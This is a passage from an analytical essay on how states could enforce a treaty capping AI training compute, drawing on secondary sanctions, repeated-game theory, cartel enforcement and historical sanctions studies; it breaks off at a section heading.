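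A US law signed at the end of 2011 applied this threat to foreign banks that handled payments for Iranian oil. It exempted banks in countries that significantly reduced their purchases, and the State Department reviewed these exemptions every 180 days. Japan, South Korea and India all bought less and received exemptions. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.1 million in 2013. The European Union caused some of that fall when it stopped buying Iranian oil and barred its insurers from covering the tankers. But the Asian buyers had no embargo of their own, and the exemptions gave them a direct reason to cut back.

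The same threat works on governments that sincerely oppose the sanctions. When the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, European governments wanted to keep the deal. The European Union forbade its companies to comply with the American measures, but the French oil company Total gave up a large Iranian gas project rather than risk its access to American finance. France, Germany and the United Kingdom set up a company to trade with Iran without using dollars, but it completed only one transaction and closed in 2023. These governments did not want Iran sanctioned at all, so they were not free riding. Their resentment gave them a reason to look for ways around the dollar.

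Evasion is easiest for those with little to lose. Small private refineries in China, which do little business in dollars, buy much of Iran's oil. Tankers bring it with their tracking devices switched off, or transfer it to other ships at sea, and traders relabel it as coming from elsewhere. The US Treasury began sanctioning some of these refineries directly in 2025.

In August 2025 the United States also penalised a whole country, putting an extra 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. India's government called this unfair and pointed out that others were still trading with Russia. China, which bought even more Russian oil, faced no such tariff. The United States removed the extra tariff in February 2026, saying that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil. Later that month, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariff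 does not authorise tariffs, though the ruling left the government able to sanction banks and companies.

Secondary sanctions stop the regress because one powerful state is willing to penalise third parties without being made to. Nobody penalises the United States if it grants a waiver or spares a large country, so the threat is only as reliable as American policy. Under an AI treaty, the threat could bring hesitant countries into sanctions against a violator that the United States opposed, but it would be useless if the United States were the violator. If China were the violator, the United States would have to persuade countries that depend heavily on Chinese trade, and China could threaten to penalise them for joining.

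## What repeated games show about credible punishment

Where no powerful state can or will impose secondary sanctions, the parties need a rule that gives each of them a reason to punish a violator, and to punish any party that fails to do so. Game theorists have worked out such rules for repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly with no known end.

### The folk theorem

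Suppose the two states in the table choose every year whether to keep to the compute ceiling. Both keep to it until one exceeds it, after which both exceed it forever. A state that cheats gains 1 in the first year, as in the table, and loses 2 in every later year. Its discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to next year's payoff relative to this year's. The later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today, so they outweigh the gain and deter cheating if δ is above one third. With a discount factor of 0.9, they are worth 18.

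The discount factor also reflects the chance that the treaty will last until next year. If a government would otherwise give next year a weight of 0.9, but sees a one-in-ten chance that the treaty will collapse for unrelated reasons before then, its discount factor falls to 0.81.

The folk theorem generalises this example. A player's minimum payoff is the lowest that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible, which is 0 in the two-state table. Any feasible outcome that gives every player more than this minimum can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Less patient players may still manage something weaker. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes climate agreements in which impatient countries emit more than would be ideal but less than they would without an agreement. The equivalent for AI would be a looser ceiling.

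The theorem shows that states could enforce a treaty without a court, but they may not, because both states exceeding the ceiling every year is also an equilibrium. The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner doubted that many states at once could sustain cooperation in this way, because the assumptions it requires are "quite strong and usually unrealistic". Norman and Trachtman's *The Customary International Law Game* replied with a repeated prisoner's dilemma among many states, and found compliance plausible where states are patient, deal with one another often, expect to go on doing so, and can see what the others have done.

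### One penalty for every failure

In the simplest proof of the folk theorem, the other players punish a cheater forever, as harshly as they can. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that these players may not want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. A punishment is credible only if those who threaten it will still prefer to carry it out after a violation.

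Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, showed that punishment can be credible if players face a penalty for cheating, another for failing to punish the cheat, another for failing to punish that failure, and so on without end. Each penalty lasts long enough to wipe out what the offender gained. This works if players do not discount the future, but it can fail if they do, as Fudenberg and Maskin show with a game in which punishing hurts the punisher more than the cheat. Each penalty in that game has to be heavier than the one before, and the players can make it heavier only by making it longer. But a player with a discount factor of 0.9 values a loss of 1 a year, starting next year and lasting forever, at only 9 today. Once deterring that player requires a penalty worth more than 9, no punishment is long enough.

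*On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (Abreu, 1988) proved that players don't need separate punishments for breaking the rule, for failing to punish the rule-breaker, and so on. Each player has one punishment, which follows any failure by that player, so there is no need, in Abreu's words, to "make the punishment fit the crime". If the player resists the punishment, it starts again from the beginning. Ten states would therefore need only eleven plans, one for normal times and one for each possible offender.

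In the ten-state example, a state saves 1.2 by staying out of sanctions. Suppose the sanctions last one year and violations are rare. Suppose too that good standing under the treaty brings each state benefits worth 0.5 a year, and that a state loses them for good if it stays out. It will join if

1.2 ≤ 0.5 × δ/(1 − δ),

which holds if δ is at least 1.2/1.7, or about 0.71. The other nine then have to shut the absentee out. If that costs each of them 0.1, a state that kept dealing with the absentee would save 0.1 and lose 0.5 in every later year, because it would have broken the same rule. Anyone who kept dealing with that state would face the same loss. The chain of penalties has no last link, and no link needs a heavier penalty than the one before.

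A discount factor of 0.71 does not seem demanding, because a government that can borrow at 5 per cent a year has a discount factor for money of about 0.95. But leaders who expect to lose office within a year may care much less about what their country loses afterwards.

Long sanctions are harder to sustain. If the ten states had to renew them every year on the same terms, a state that always stayed out would save 1.2 each year. A yearly loss of 0.5 would not deter it, however patient it was. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss would have to be at least 1.33 a year to deter it. Permanent exclusion also leaves the absentee with nothing more to lose, so drafters may want to offer it a way back. All these calculations assume that everyone can see who punished and who did not.

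### Forgiving the violator

Under Abreu's rule, each state punishes because it expects the others to, but the states as a group may prefer not to punish. Suppose state B has exceeded the ceiling in the two-state example. Both states get 0 a year for ever if they carry out the threat, and 2 a year each if they agree to forgive the violation. Governments can talk to each other, so B will propose forgiveness. If B expected A to accept, the threat never deterred it. Game theorists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if its punishers would not jointly prefer to forgive the violator.

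Two states can meet this condition with a milder punishment called Getting Even. The cheat keeps to the ceiling for one year while the other state exceeds it, and then both keep to it again. In that year the punisher gets 3, more than the 2 it would get by forgiving. The cheat gets −1 but accepts this because it is the only way back to 2 a year.

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, a working paper published in a journal in 1999, extended Getting Even to *N* identical states. A state cooperates by keeping the rule, at a cost of *c*. Each cooperating state adds *b* to the payoff of every defector and *d* to the payoff of every cooperator, including itself. When *z* states cooperate, each defector therefore gets *bz* and each cooperator gets −*c* + *dz*. In the simplest case, *b* = *d* and everyone benefits equally. The compute-ceiling example was of this kind, with *b*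 = *d* = 3 and *c* = 4.

Suppose one state has cheated and is now cooperating alone to make amends, while the other *N* − 1 punish it by defecting. Since only one state is cooperating, each punisher gets *b*. If they forgave the cheat, all *N* would cooperate and each would get *bN* − *c*. They prefer to punish only if

*b* ≥ *bN* − *c*, or *N* ≤ *c*/*b* + 1.

Barrett's general condition, *N* ≤ (*b* + *c*)/*d*, is equivalent when *b* = *d*. The states must also gain from cooperating, so *N* must be larger than *c*/*b*. The table shows the result for *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5.

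| Number of states | Each punisher gets by punishing | Each gets by forgiving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 6.5 |

Three states have no reason to cooperate. Four states gain 0.5 each by cooperating and would rather punish a state that cheats than forgive it, so their agreement holds. Ten states would gain 6.5 each, but because they would gain so much from cooperating, they would forgive a state that cheats at once. All ten know this, so the threat of punishment isn't credible.

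The condition implies that a group can sustain full cooperation only if no member gains more than *b* from it. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 149, a group of up to 150 states can do so, but even at that size each state gains only 1. Barrett concluded that states are least able to enforce a treaty themselves where cooperation is most needed. For the compute ceiling, with *b* = 3 and *c* = 4, the limit is two states, so the twenty states that stood to gain 56 each could not credibly threaten one another in this way.

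States mostly keep the treaties they sign. Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that they do so because of a norm of compliance, and that treaties rarely provide for sanctions and states rarely use them. Barrett therefore also worked out what would happen if every signatory complied automatically. When *b* = *d*, the largest group that can sustain full cooperation is no bigger than when signatories can cheat, because a state that would never break a treaty can still decline to join one. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, four of the ten states would sign and gain 0.5 each, while the six outside would get 4 each.

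Helland and Hovi (2004), in *The Theory of Full International Cooperation*, tested Barrett's model on 40 students in Oslo. In each round, members of groups of five or ten chose whether to pay for a contribution that gave everyone in the group 3 units. The game continued after each round with a probability of 0.9. The model predicts that more people will contribute when contributing costs more, because a higher cost makes forgiving less attractive. It predicted three contributors at a cost of 6 units and five at a cost of 12. Instead, as the cost rose, the share who contributed fell from 42.7 to 17.1 per cent in the groups of five and from 49.5 to 33 per cent in the groups of ten. It also fell when the researchers explained the equilibrium and picked at random the students who were supposed to contribute.

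The published version, *Renegotiation Proofness and Climate Agreements* (Helland and Hovi, 2008), reports "very little support" for the model's predictions. At the lower cost, nearly half the members of the large groups contributed, although the model allows only three in ten. But the students could not talk to one another, so nobody who had cheated could propose a fresh start. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the model's forecast of how many will cooperate than against the worry that governments will renegotiate instead of punishing.

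### Letting only some states punish

Barrett's limit is so low because all the other states have to stop cooperating to punish one. In later models, some of them can keep cooperating. *Regional versus global cooperation for climate control* (Asheim, Froyn and colleagues, 2006) models two regional agreements in which only the countries in the cheat's own region punish it. With *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, this sustains two groups of four, so eight states cooperate instead of four.

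Froyn and Hovi (2008) went further by letting the treaty fix the number of punishers. Fujita and Takashima (2016), in *Literature Review of Repeated Game Analyses on International Environmental Agreements*, give the conditions under which this works. For *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, those conditions yield three punishers, even in a group of ten. The three stop cooperating for one year, while the violator and the other six cooperate.

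| | That year's payoff if three punish | That year's payoff if all forgive |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the three punishers | 7 | 6.5 |
| The cheat | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Each of the six others | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The three punishers each gain 0.5 by punishing, so they will not agree to forgive. Adding a fourth would lower each punisher's payoff to 6, and they would rather forgive. Two would be too few to deter anyone, since a cheating state gains 2.5 in the year of the violation and loses only 1 per punisher the next year. With three punishers it loses 3, so it complies if its discount factor is at least 0.83. All ten states can then cooperate and gain 6.5 a year each, which was impossible in Barrett's model.

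In these models, countries either cut their emissions or do not. *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation* (Asheim and Holtsmark, 2009) shows that the result also holds when countries can choose any level of emissions, provided the discount factor is high enough. The discount factor depends partly on how fast the parties find and punish a violation, because the violator keeps its gains until then. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.9 reaches 0.83 only if punishment follows within about 21 months. The first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, lasted five years, and Fujita and Takashima note that violations would come to light no sooner than two or three years after it ended. If punishment comes eight years after a violation, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 shrinks to 0.43.

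Barrett had considered letting only some states punish, but rejected the idea in an appendix because the states that carry on cooperating would be better off forgiving. In the ten-state case, the six others lose 3 each in the year of punishment, or 18 in total, while the three punishers gain 1.5 in total. The six could therefore pay the three not to punish and still be much better off. The disagreement is about who has to consent before a punishment is dropped. The treaty holds if the three can refuse and no one can buy them off, but governments can usually trade favours, so the three will probably be offered something they prefer to punishing.

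A treaty can also avoid the problem by asking less of its members. Fujita and Takashima describe a later model of Barrett's in which every country joins but each does only part of what would be best. With ten states, *b* = 1 and *c* = 3.5, each could gain at most about 2.6 a year instead of 6.5 by making about 40 per cent of the full effort. Partial cuts in emissions bring partial benefits, but a compute ceiling may not. If it is set above the point at which developers lose control of their systems, it would not prevent the disaster even if every state complied.

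### Resuming dangerous training as a punishment

Helland and Hovi list the assumptions behind Barrett's model, including that a country can punish only by giving up its own efforts, which saves it money. This assumption fits AI especially badly, because the equivalent under an AI treaty would be to answer a violation by training above the ceiling too.

A government that fears such systems would not benefit from resuming its own programme. If it loses 4 and gains 5 from its own restraint, as in one version of the compute-ceiling example, resuming leaves it worse off by 1, and the violator knows this. The threat is more believable from the governments that fear the systems least, but they are also the most likely to break the treaty themselves. Every resumed programme would also add its own risk of an accident. Getting Even assumes that everyone can return to normal after a year of punishment,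 which might not be possible after a serious loss of control.

States would also have to stay able to resume. Harstad finds a similar difficulty in climate agreements. A country with plenty of renewable energy has little reason to burn more fossil fuel, so it cannot credibly threaten to, and in some cases the best self-enforcing agreement would have to penalise countries for investing too much in renewables. An AI treaty that relied on the threat to resume would need its members to keep large data centres and trained staff in reserve. Inspectors would then have more to watch, and a government that decided to break the treaty could do so faster.

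Fudenberg and Maskin give an extreme example in which three players always receive the same payoff. Nobody can punish one of them without punishing all three, and the folk theorem fails. Their version of the theorem for three or more players needs a way to reward punishers without rewarding the offender. A treaty whose members could punish a violator only by withholding shared safety would be close to this example.

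The penalty for breaking an AI treaty therefore has to come from another field, such as trade. Barrett likewise argued that trade sanctions may help enforce environmental treaties where withdrawing the public good cannot. Norman and Trachtman argue more broadly that when states turn a rule into international law, they also put the rest of the legal system at stake, so each state has more to lose by breaking the rule.

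Penalties from another field also have to survive renegotiation. In the ten-state example they do, as long as sanctions can still stop the violation, because each state nets 6 if all ten punish and nothing if they forgive. But once the violator has finished training its system and copied it to places that sanctions cannot reach, each state would lose 2 by punishing and gain nothing. The ten would then prefer to forgive, unless they cared enough about deterring the next violator.

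Penalties on states that don't join the sanctions raise the same problem. Excluding such a state from ordinary trade also hurts its trading partners, so they will want to readmit it. If it instead loses its share of a jointly owned data centre, the other owners can use that share themselves and have less reason to lift the penalty.

### A lead that ends the game

All of this assumes there will be later rounds in which to punish. If players know which round is the last, none has a reason to cooperate in it. The threat of punishment in the last round therefore can't deter defection in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. An uncertain end does less damage, since it only lowers the discount factor. Fudenberg and Maskin also show that cooperation can survive a known end if the game is long enough and each player sees even a small chance that another would punish against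 its own interest.

A violator might be able to end the game by gaining a decisive lead, meaning an advantage in AI so large that the other states could no longer punish it. Suppose that in the two-state example, exceeding the ceiling gives a state some chance of such a lead. If the attempt fails, the state suffers the usual punishment, which lowers its total payoff by 18 at a discount factor of 0.9. If it succeeds, the state escapes the punishment and wins a prize. With a prize worth 10, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 61 per cent. With a prize worth 100, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. Doubling the punishment would raise that threshold only to 26 per cent, because a violator that wins never suffers it.

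This concern depends on AI speeding up its own development. With most technologies, rivals catch up by copying the leader. But if a system trained above the treaty's ceiling could do the research needed to build a better one, a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking. Before other governments had agreed on a response, the violator might be able to use its systems to break into their networks, find substitutes for the goods they withheld, or defend its data centres against sabotage.

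But a lead in AI does not by itself give a state power over others. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Countries with nuclear weapons could still threaten a violator that had far better AI, unless that AI let it find and disable their missiles and submarines. Better systems also need chips, electricity and factories, which take time to build and may come from other countries. Rivals may steal the system, or the violator may lose control of it and gain nothing.

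The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks, because a bomb does not help to design the next one, as an AI system might. But a state would have to turn its research lead into a military one before other states reacted, so a lead that puts it beyond punishment is harder to achieve than a large lead. Deterrence depends mostly on what the violator's government believes, so a government that wrongly expects to win outright is as hard to deter with later penalties as one that is right.

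The prospect of a decisive lead could also end the free riding, even though it makes later punishment useless. A government that thought it was about to fall permanently under another's power might well value stopping the violation at more than 25, the level above which a state in the ten-state example would punish alone. But governments would have to come to believe this while the violator was still training its system, and they would need a measure that works within months. A tariff that takes years to hurt would be too slow, however many states joined in.

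## What cartels show about enforcing agreements without courts

Cartels, groups of firms that agree to keep prices high or limit what they sell, have had to punish violators without a court in practice, as states do in the repeated-game models. Where cartels are illegal, a firm cannot sue another for breaking the agreement. Each firm is tempted to cheat because, if the others charge 10 for something that costs 6 to make, it can secretly charge 9.90, take their customers and still make almost 4 on each sale. The traditional response to cheating is a price war, in which every firm cuts its prices and the punishers lose profits along with the cheat.

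Once the others in a price war have cut their prices, a firm that keeps its own price high loses its customers, so it joins out of self-interest. But in the ten-state sanctions example, a state gains 1.2 by staying out, whatever the others do. Second-order free riding is therefore a smaller problem for cartels than for states that impose sanctions. Cartels have more trouble finding out who cheated and keeping members from leaving.

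### Detecting secret price cuts

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) argued that enforcing a cartel is mainly a matter of detection. Once rivals learn of a price cut they match it, and the cheat gains nothing. A cheat therefore needs secrecy, which becomes harder to keep as more customers receive the discount. If rivals have a probability *p* of hearing about any one discount, the probability that they hear about at least one of *n* discounts is

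1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If rivals have a 1 per cent chance of learning about a secret discount to any one customer (*p* = 0.01), they have a 63 per cent chance of detecting discounts to 100 customers and an almost 100 per cent chance of detecting discounts to 1,000. Stigler therefore expected cartel members to keep to the agreed price for small shops but secretly give discounts to large chains.

The same formula applies to a state that buys chips in breach of an AI treaty. If each shipment has a 1 per cent chance of discovery, a state that needs 100 small shipments will probably be caught, and one that needs a single large shipment probably won't. But this assumes that each discovery is independent of the rest, and a smuggler who always uses the same reliable middleman may stay hidden for much longer than the formula predicts.

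If nobody reveals the discounts, firms have to infer cheating from the customers they lose. Carlton and Peltzman (2010), in *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly*, compare this to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20, which could be bad luck. With a fair die, a player would lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8 per cent of the time, at least 40 out of 100 about 2 per cent of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 almost never. The player therefore has to lose many rounds before being nearly certain of having been cheated.

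Cheating is also harder to notice when there are more firms. Stigler calculated how many sales a cheat could win from a rival before the rival became suspicious. With 100 buyers, nine-tenths of whom normally return to the same seller, a cheat in a group of three could win about 6 per cent of an average firm's sales from each of its two rivals, or 12 per cent in total. In a group of ten, it could win about 5.4 per cent from each of nine rivals, or 49 per cent in total. Each loss would be small, but the rivals would notice the cheating much sooner if they compared their losses.

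### Leaving and joining

A firm can also avoid the restrictions openly by leaving the cartel. It then benefits from the high price while selling as much as it likes. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and three co-authors worked out when a cartel can survive this. A cartel is internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining.

Economists later applied the same test to treaties. In an example published by the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries suffer from one another's pollution. Each country outside the treaty cuts its pollution by 40 units, which is best for it alone. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member cuts by 40 units times the number of members.

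| Members of the treaty | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

If all ten countries belong to the treaty and one leaves, it loses 7,200 from the extra pollution but saves 19,800 by making smaller cuts, so it ends up with 32,600 instead of 20,000. Countries keep leaving until three members remain. Each of the three would get 4,600 whether it stayed or left, and an outsider that joined them would drop from 6,200 to 5,600. Together the ten countries get 57,200 with this three-member treaty, compared with 38,000 without a treaty and 200,000 if they all belonged.

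When a country leaves, the remaining members make smaller cuts themselves, which punishes it. This punishment is credible because smaller cuts are now in their own interest, but it is too mild to keep a large treaty together. Barrett (1994) analysed a model of this kind and a repeated game in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In both, treaties could achieve little when many countries shared the resource.

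Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, think this is too pessimistic. In their model, countries can abandon a treaty and negotiate again. Members of a small treaty soon abandon it because they have little to lose, but members of a large one may stay because the next round of talks could produce a small treaty. Patient countries can therefore reach an effective agreement after several failures, provided they believe success is possible but far from certain. This is encouraging for climate treaties, but governments trying to limit AI may not have time for several failures.

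### Punishing on doubtful evidence

Stigler's firms suffer from cheating while they wait for better evidence. They could instead punish on weak evidence and accept that they will sometimes be wrong. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. A low price may mean a firm sold too much, or only that demand was weak. The firms agree on a trigger price, and whenever the market price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed period and then return to the agreement.

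In Green and Porter's illustration, weak demand triggers a price war in 2.5 per cent of normal weeks. Each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one a year. If each firm earns 10 a week in normal times and 6 during a price war, it averages 9.2 a week and earns 32 less in a price war than in ten average weeks. If cheating for a week raises the chance of a price war from 2.5 to 10 per cent, the cheat's expected loss is 0.075 × 32, or 2.4, ignoring discounting. A firm that would gain less than 2.4 by cheating keeps to the agreement.

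Nobody cheats in this model, and all the firms know that. They still have to go through with the price wars, because if they excused low prices, a firm could cheat without risk. The price wars reduce each firm's profit by an average of 0.8 a week, or 8 per cent of its normal profit.

An AI treaty could use a similar rule and impose sanctions whenever a state cannot account for more than a certain number of chip-hours. Governments would be tempted to waive the sanctions, as in the models with renegotiation, and here they could plausibly argue that the accused was innocent. But Green and Porter's firms have to punish everyone because they cannot single out a suspect, whereas inspectors would usually know whose chip-hours were missing. Governments could therefore penalize only that state, and could let it explain first.

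Green and Porter thought their model fitted American railways in the 1880s, which had repeated price wars. The economist Paul MacAvoy had concluded that railway cartels failed because their members could not stop one another from cheating. A price war can be a sign that a cartel is punishing cheating or that it is collapsing, so prices alone may not be enough to tell which happened.

### How long cartels last and why they end

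*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many studies of cartels and found average lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but others survived for decades. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown.

Levenstein and Suslow also looked at case studies of 19 industries, in which cartels had formed 50 times. Competition from new firms ended just over a third of these cartels, bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. In broader surveys, cheating and disagreement together ended between 24 and 59 per cent of cartels, but those figures include open quarrels over market shares. The case studies may understate cheating, because successful cartels leave more records and attract more researchers.

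Governments were also trying to break up many of these cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that international cartels became more likely to end, from any cause, after competition authorities stepped up enforcement in 1995. States that sign an AI treaty have an advantage over cartels because they can meet, inspect and keep records openly.

The cartels that lasted seldom relied on price wars. Their members preferred to monitor one another, often through a trade association or a joint sales agency that left them no chance to offer secret discounts. They also found cheaper penalties. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less. This purchase took back some of the cheat's gain and compensated a company that had lost sales, at no cost to the other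 members.

### The Sugar Institute

Records of the Sugar Institute's meetings show in unusual detail how a cartel dealt with cheating. Fourteen firms that refined nearly all the cane sugar in the United States founded the Institute in December 1927, and it operated until the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1936. Louis Placé, a vice-president of one of the refineries, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on the meetings. *Rules, Communication and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to compare the refiners' behaviour with the theory of collusion.

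The institute made its members announce their prices publicly, though it never fixed those prices directly, and it banned almost everything that could disguise a discount. A refiner could sell good sugar cheaply to a favoured customer by calling it water-damaged, so the institute required full details of every sale of damaged sugar. It even refused to let buyers in Buffalo receive sugar by barge at the higher railway rate, because it feared that refiners would use barges to hide discounts. The rules made the business less efficient, but they worked, and the refiners' margin rose by 20 to 25 cents per hundred pounds and more than doubled as a share of the price.

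Some members cheated anyway. At the weekly meetings, an accused refiner could argue that it had done nothing wrong or that the rules allowed what it had done. The others usually let occasional violations pass. If a refiner cheated openly or repeatedly, the others cheated in the same way and to the same extent, and they responded harshly only to cheating on a massive scale. Models such as Green and Porter's predict a return to full competition rather than this graduated response.

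Outsiders did more visible damage. Imported refined sugar, mostly from Cuba, rose from less than half a per cent of American consumption to 6 per cent in the institute's first year and almost 15 per cent in 1933. The institute could not discipline these producers, because they had never joined.

### Saudi Arabia and OPEC

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is closer to a treaty, because its members are states. Levenstein and Suslow left state-run cartels out of their review because governments also pursue stability at home and influence abroad. In the early 1980s, Saudi Arabia kept the oil price up by cutting its own output while other members exceeded their quotas. It pumped about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 but less than 2.5 million in the summer of 1985. It then more than doubled its output within a year. The oil price fell from about 27 dollars a barrel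 to little more than 10, and in December 1986 OPEC's members agreed on new quotas.

This was much cheaper for Saudi Arabia than for the others. Selling 2.4 million barrels a day at 27 dollars each brings in about 65 million dollars, and selling 5 million at 12 dollars brings in 60 million. A country already pumping at full capacity would have lost more than half its oil income. Saudi Arabia may have cared more about winning back customers than about punishing cheats, which would explain why it acted without waiting for others. But the low price also hurt producers that had kept to their quotas, and it didn't deter cheating for long. By 1990, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were well above their quotas again.

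Something similar happened in 2025 in OPEC+, which includes Russia, Kazakhstan and several other producers. Kazakhstan pumped about 1.85 million barrels a day in March, against a target of about 1.47 million, and said foreign companies controlled its largest fields. Eight countries, including Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan, then agreed to raise their combined target for May by 411,000 barrels a day, three times the planned increase. Many analysts saw this as a Saudi attempt to discipline Kazakhstan and Iraq, though Saudi Arabia also wanted a larger market share. Kazakhstan kept exceeding its target.

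States can also leave a cartel. Angola quit OPEC at the start of 2024 after rejecting a lower target, which left twelve members. By November 2026, seven of the eight OPEC+ countries were still setting targets together, without the United Arab Emirates, according to Enerdata's *OPEC+ maintains crude oil production targets for December 2026* (2026). MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reported that most of the alliance's Gulf members were producing well below their targets because the conflict between Iran and the United States had disrupted their exports. Their low output is therefore not evidence that they would have complied in a normal year.

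OPEC+ was also struggling to agree on new quotas. Iraq held up an assessment of how much each member could produce, and a meeting on 29 November ended without agreement on key issues (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*). The alliance postponed its decision on future quotas until June 2027 (Waters, *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas*). Parties to an AI treaty could face a similar dispute whenever better algorithms required a lower compute ceiling.

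### What carries over to a compute limit

Cartels are easier to sustain with fewer members. In a simple model, a firm that cheats takes the whole market for one period, after which the cartel ends. With *n* equal firms, each keeps to the agreement only if its discount factor is at least 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.9 for ten. This is encouraging for controls on AI chips, which have few suppliers. Levenstein and Suslow also found successful cartels in industries with many firms, but these almost always relied on a trade association. An inspection agency might do the same job for a treaty with many members.

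Detection has to be faster for an AI treaty than for most cartels. The sugar refiners could wait for a pattern of cheating to emerge, because each secret discount did little harm. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each month of noticing a forbidden training run. They would have an 88 per cent chance of noticing a six-month run before it ends, but only a 51 per cent chance of noticing a two-month run. The other states would still need time to respond after the run was noticed.

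Saudi Arabia could threaten other oil producers because it had idle wells. States could not safely use idle data centres in the same way, but other kinds of spare capacity would help them punish a violator. A country loses less by joining an embargo if it has a stockpile of the minerals it buys from the violator, or a second supplier for them, and the violator can see this in advance.

Punishers also have to be free to act. When war stopped a German bromine cartel from exporting, the American company Dow Chemical realised the cartel could no longer punish it and began selling in markets reserved for the Germans. A state could likewise break an AI treaty while the others were busy with a war or a financial crisis.

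Cartels and an AI treaty differ most in how much cheating they can survive. The Sugar Institute stayed profitable while some of its members cheated and imports grew. But a single training run above the treaty's ceiling, even by a state that never signed, could produce a system that nobody can control. The parties could leave a margin for error by setting the ceiling well below the level they consider dangerous, then treat small violations much as the sugar refiners did, by asking for an explanation and a correction. But a lower ceiling requires each state to give up more, which increases the temptation to cheat. Stigler advised cartels with weak enforcement to ask less of their members by setting a price only slightly above the competitive one.

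## How joint sanctions have held up in practice

Governments that impose sanctions give up trade they would rather keep, unlike cartel members joining a price war, so sanctions are a more direct test of whether states leave punishment to others. In most joint sanctions, one state, usually the United States, decides to punish the target and then tries to recruit others.

A state that leads sanctions usually gets little help from others. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, used sanctions cases from 1914 to 1990. The leading state had no cooperation from other states in 61 of 110 cases, and significant cooperation in only 10. In those 10, the leading state alone accounted for about 21 per cent of the target's trade, and all the sanctioning states together for 56 per cent. These figures don't show how much free riding there was, because many of the states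 that stayed out may not have wanted the target punished.

### Recruiting other states

Martin (1992) argued in *Coercive Cooperation* that other states join sanctions only if the leading state threatens them or offers them something in return, and they believe it will follow through. Martin (1993) argued in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* that they are more likely to believe a leading state that has accepted heavy losses itself or has acted through an international organisation, because backing down would then embarrass it.

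In 99 cases since 1945, Martin found that other states cooperated more when sanctions were expensive for the leading state. This is surprising, since a leader that pays heavily gives the others an excuse to do less. But the pattern could arise because grave violations give every government, including the leader's, more reason to accept losses. Martin's estimates of how many states will join are also imprecise, with margins of error wide enough to include a leader acting alone.

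Martin's book covers the Falklands War of 1982. Two weeks after Argentina invaded the islands, the European Community, to which Britain belonged, banned imports from Argentina. When the ban came up for renewal in May, Ireland and Italy dropped out and the others carried on. Ireland's government objected to Britain's use of force, so it was opposing the policy rather than free riding. It is harder to judge whether Italy was free riding, because its close family and business ties with Argentina made sanctions unusually painful.

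A leading state's past conduct may also affect whether others join its sanctions. In *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, Walentek studied 145 cases between 1945 and 2005 in which a state threatened sanctions through an international organisation. Walentek measured each leading state's reputation by its commitment in its last five sanctions cases, and its experience with the other members by how long it had belonged to the organisation. The estimates imply that a new member with a weak reputation has about a 21 per cent chance of finding at least one partner, rising to 56 per cent after twenty years of membership. For a state with a strong reputation, the chance is about 80 per cent however long it has been a member. In later work with more cases, Walentek again found that reputation mattered and that long membership helped only states with a weak one.

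These results fit the repeated-game models, in which states cooperate because others can see their past behavior, but years of membership are a rough measure of how often states deal with one another. The study also counts sanctions as joint once a second state takes part, even if that state does little or soon stops.

Walentek also looked for private gains from punishing. Between 1948 and 1999, American presidents who imposed sanctions alone gained about two percentage points in approval over the next three months, compared with those who only threatened to. They had no detectable extra gain when other countries joined. Popularity at home may therefore help explain why leaders impose sanctions, but not why they look for partners.

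### Why larger coalitions did not succeed more often

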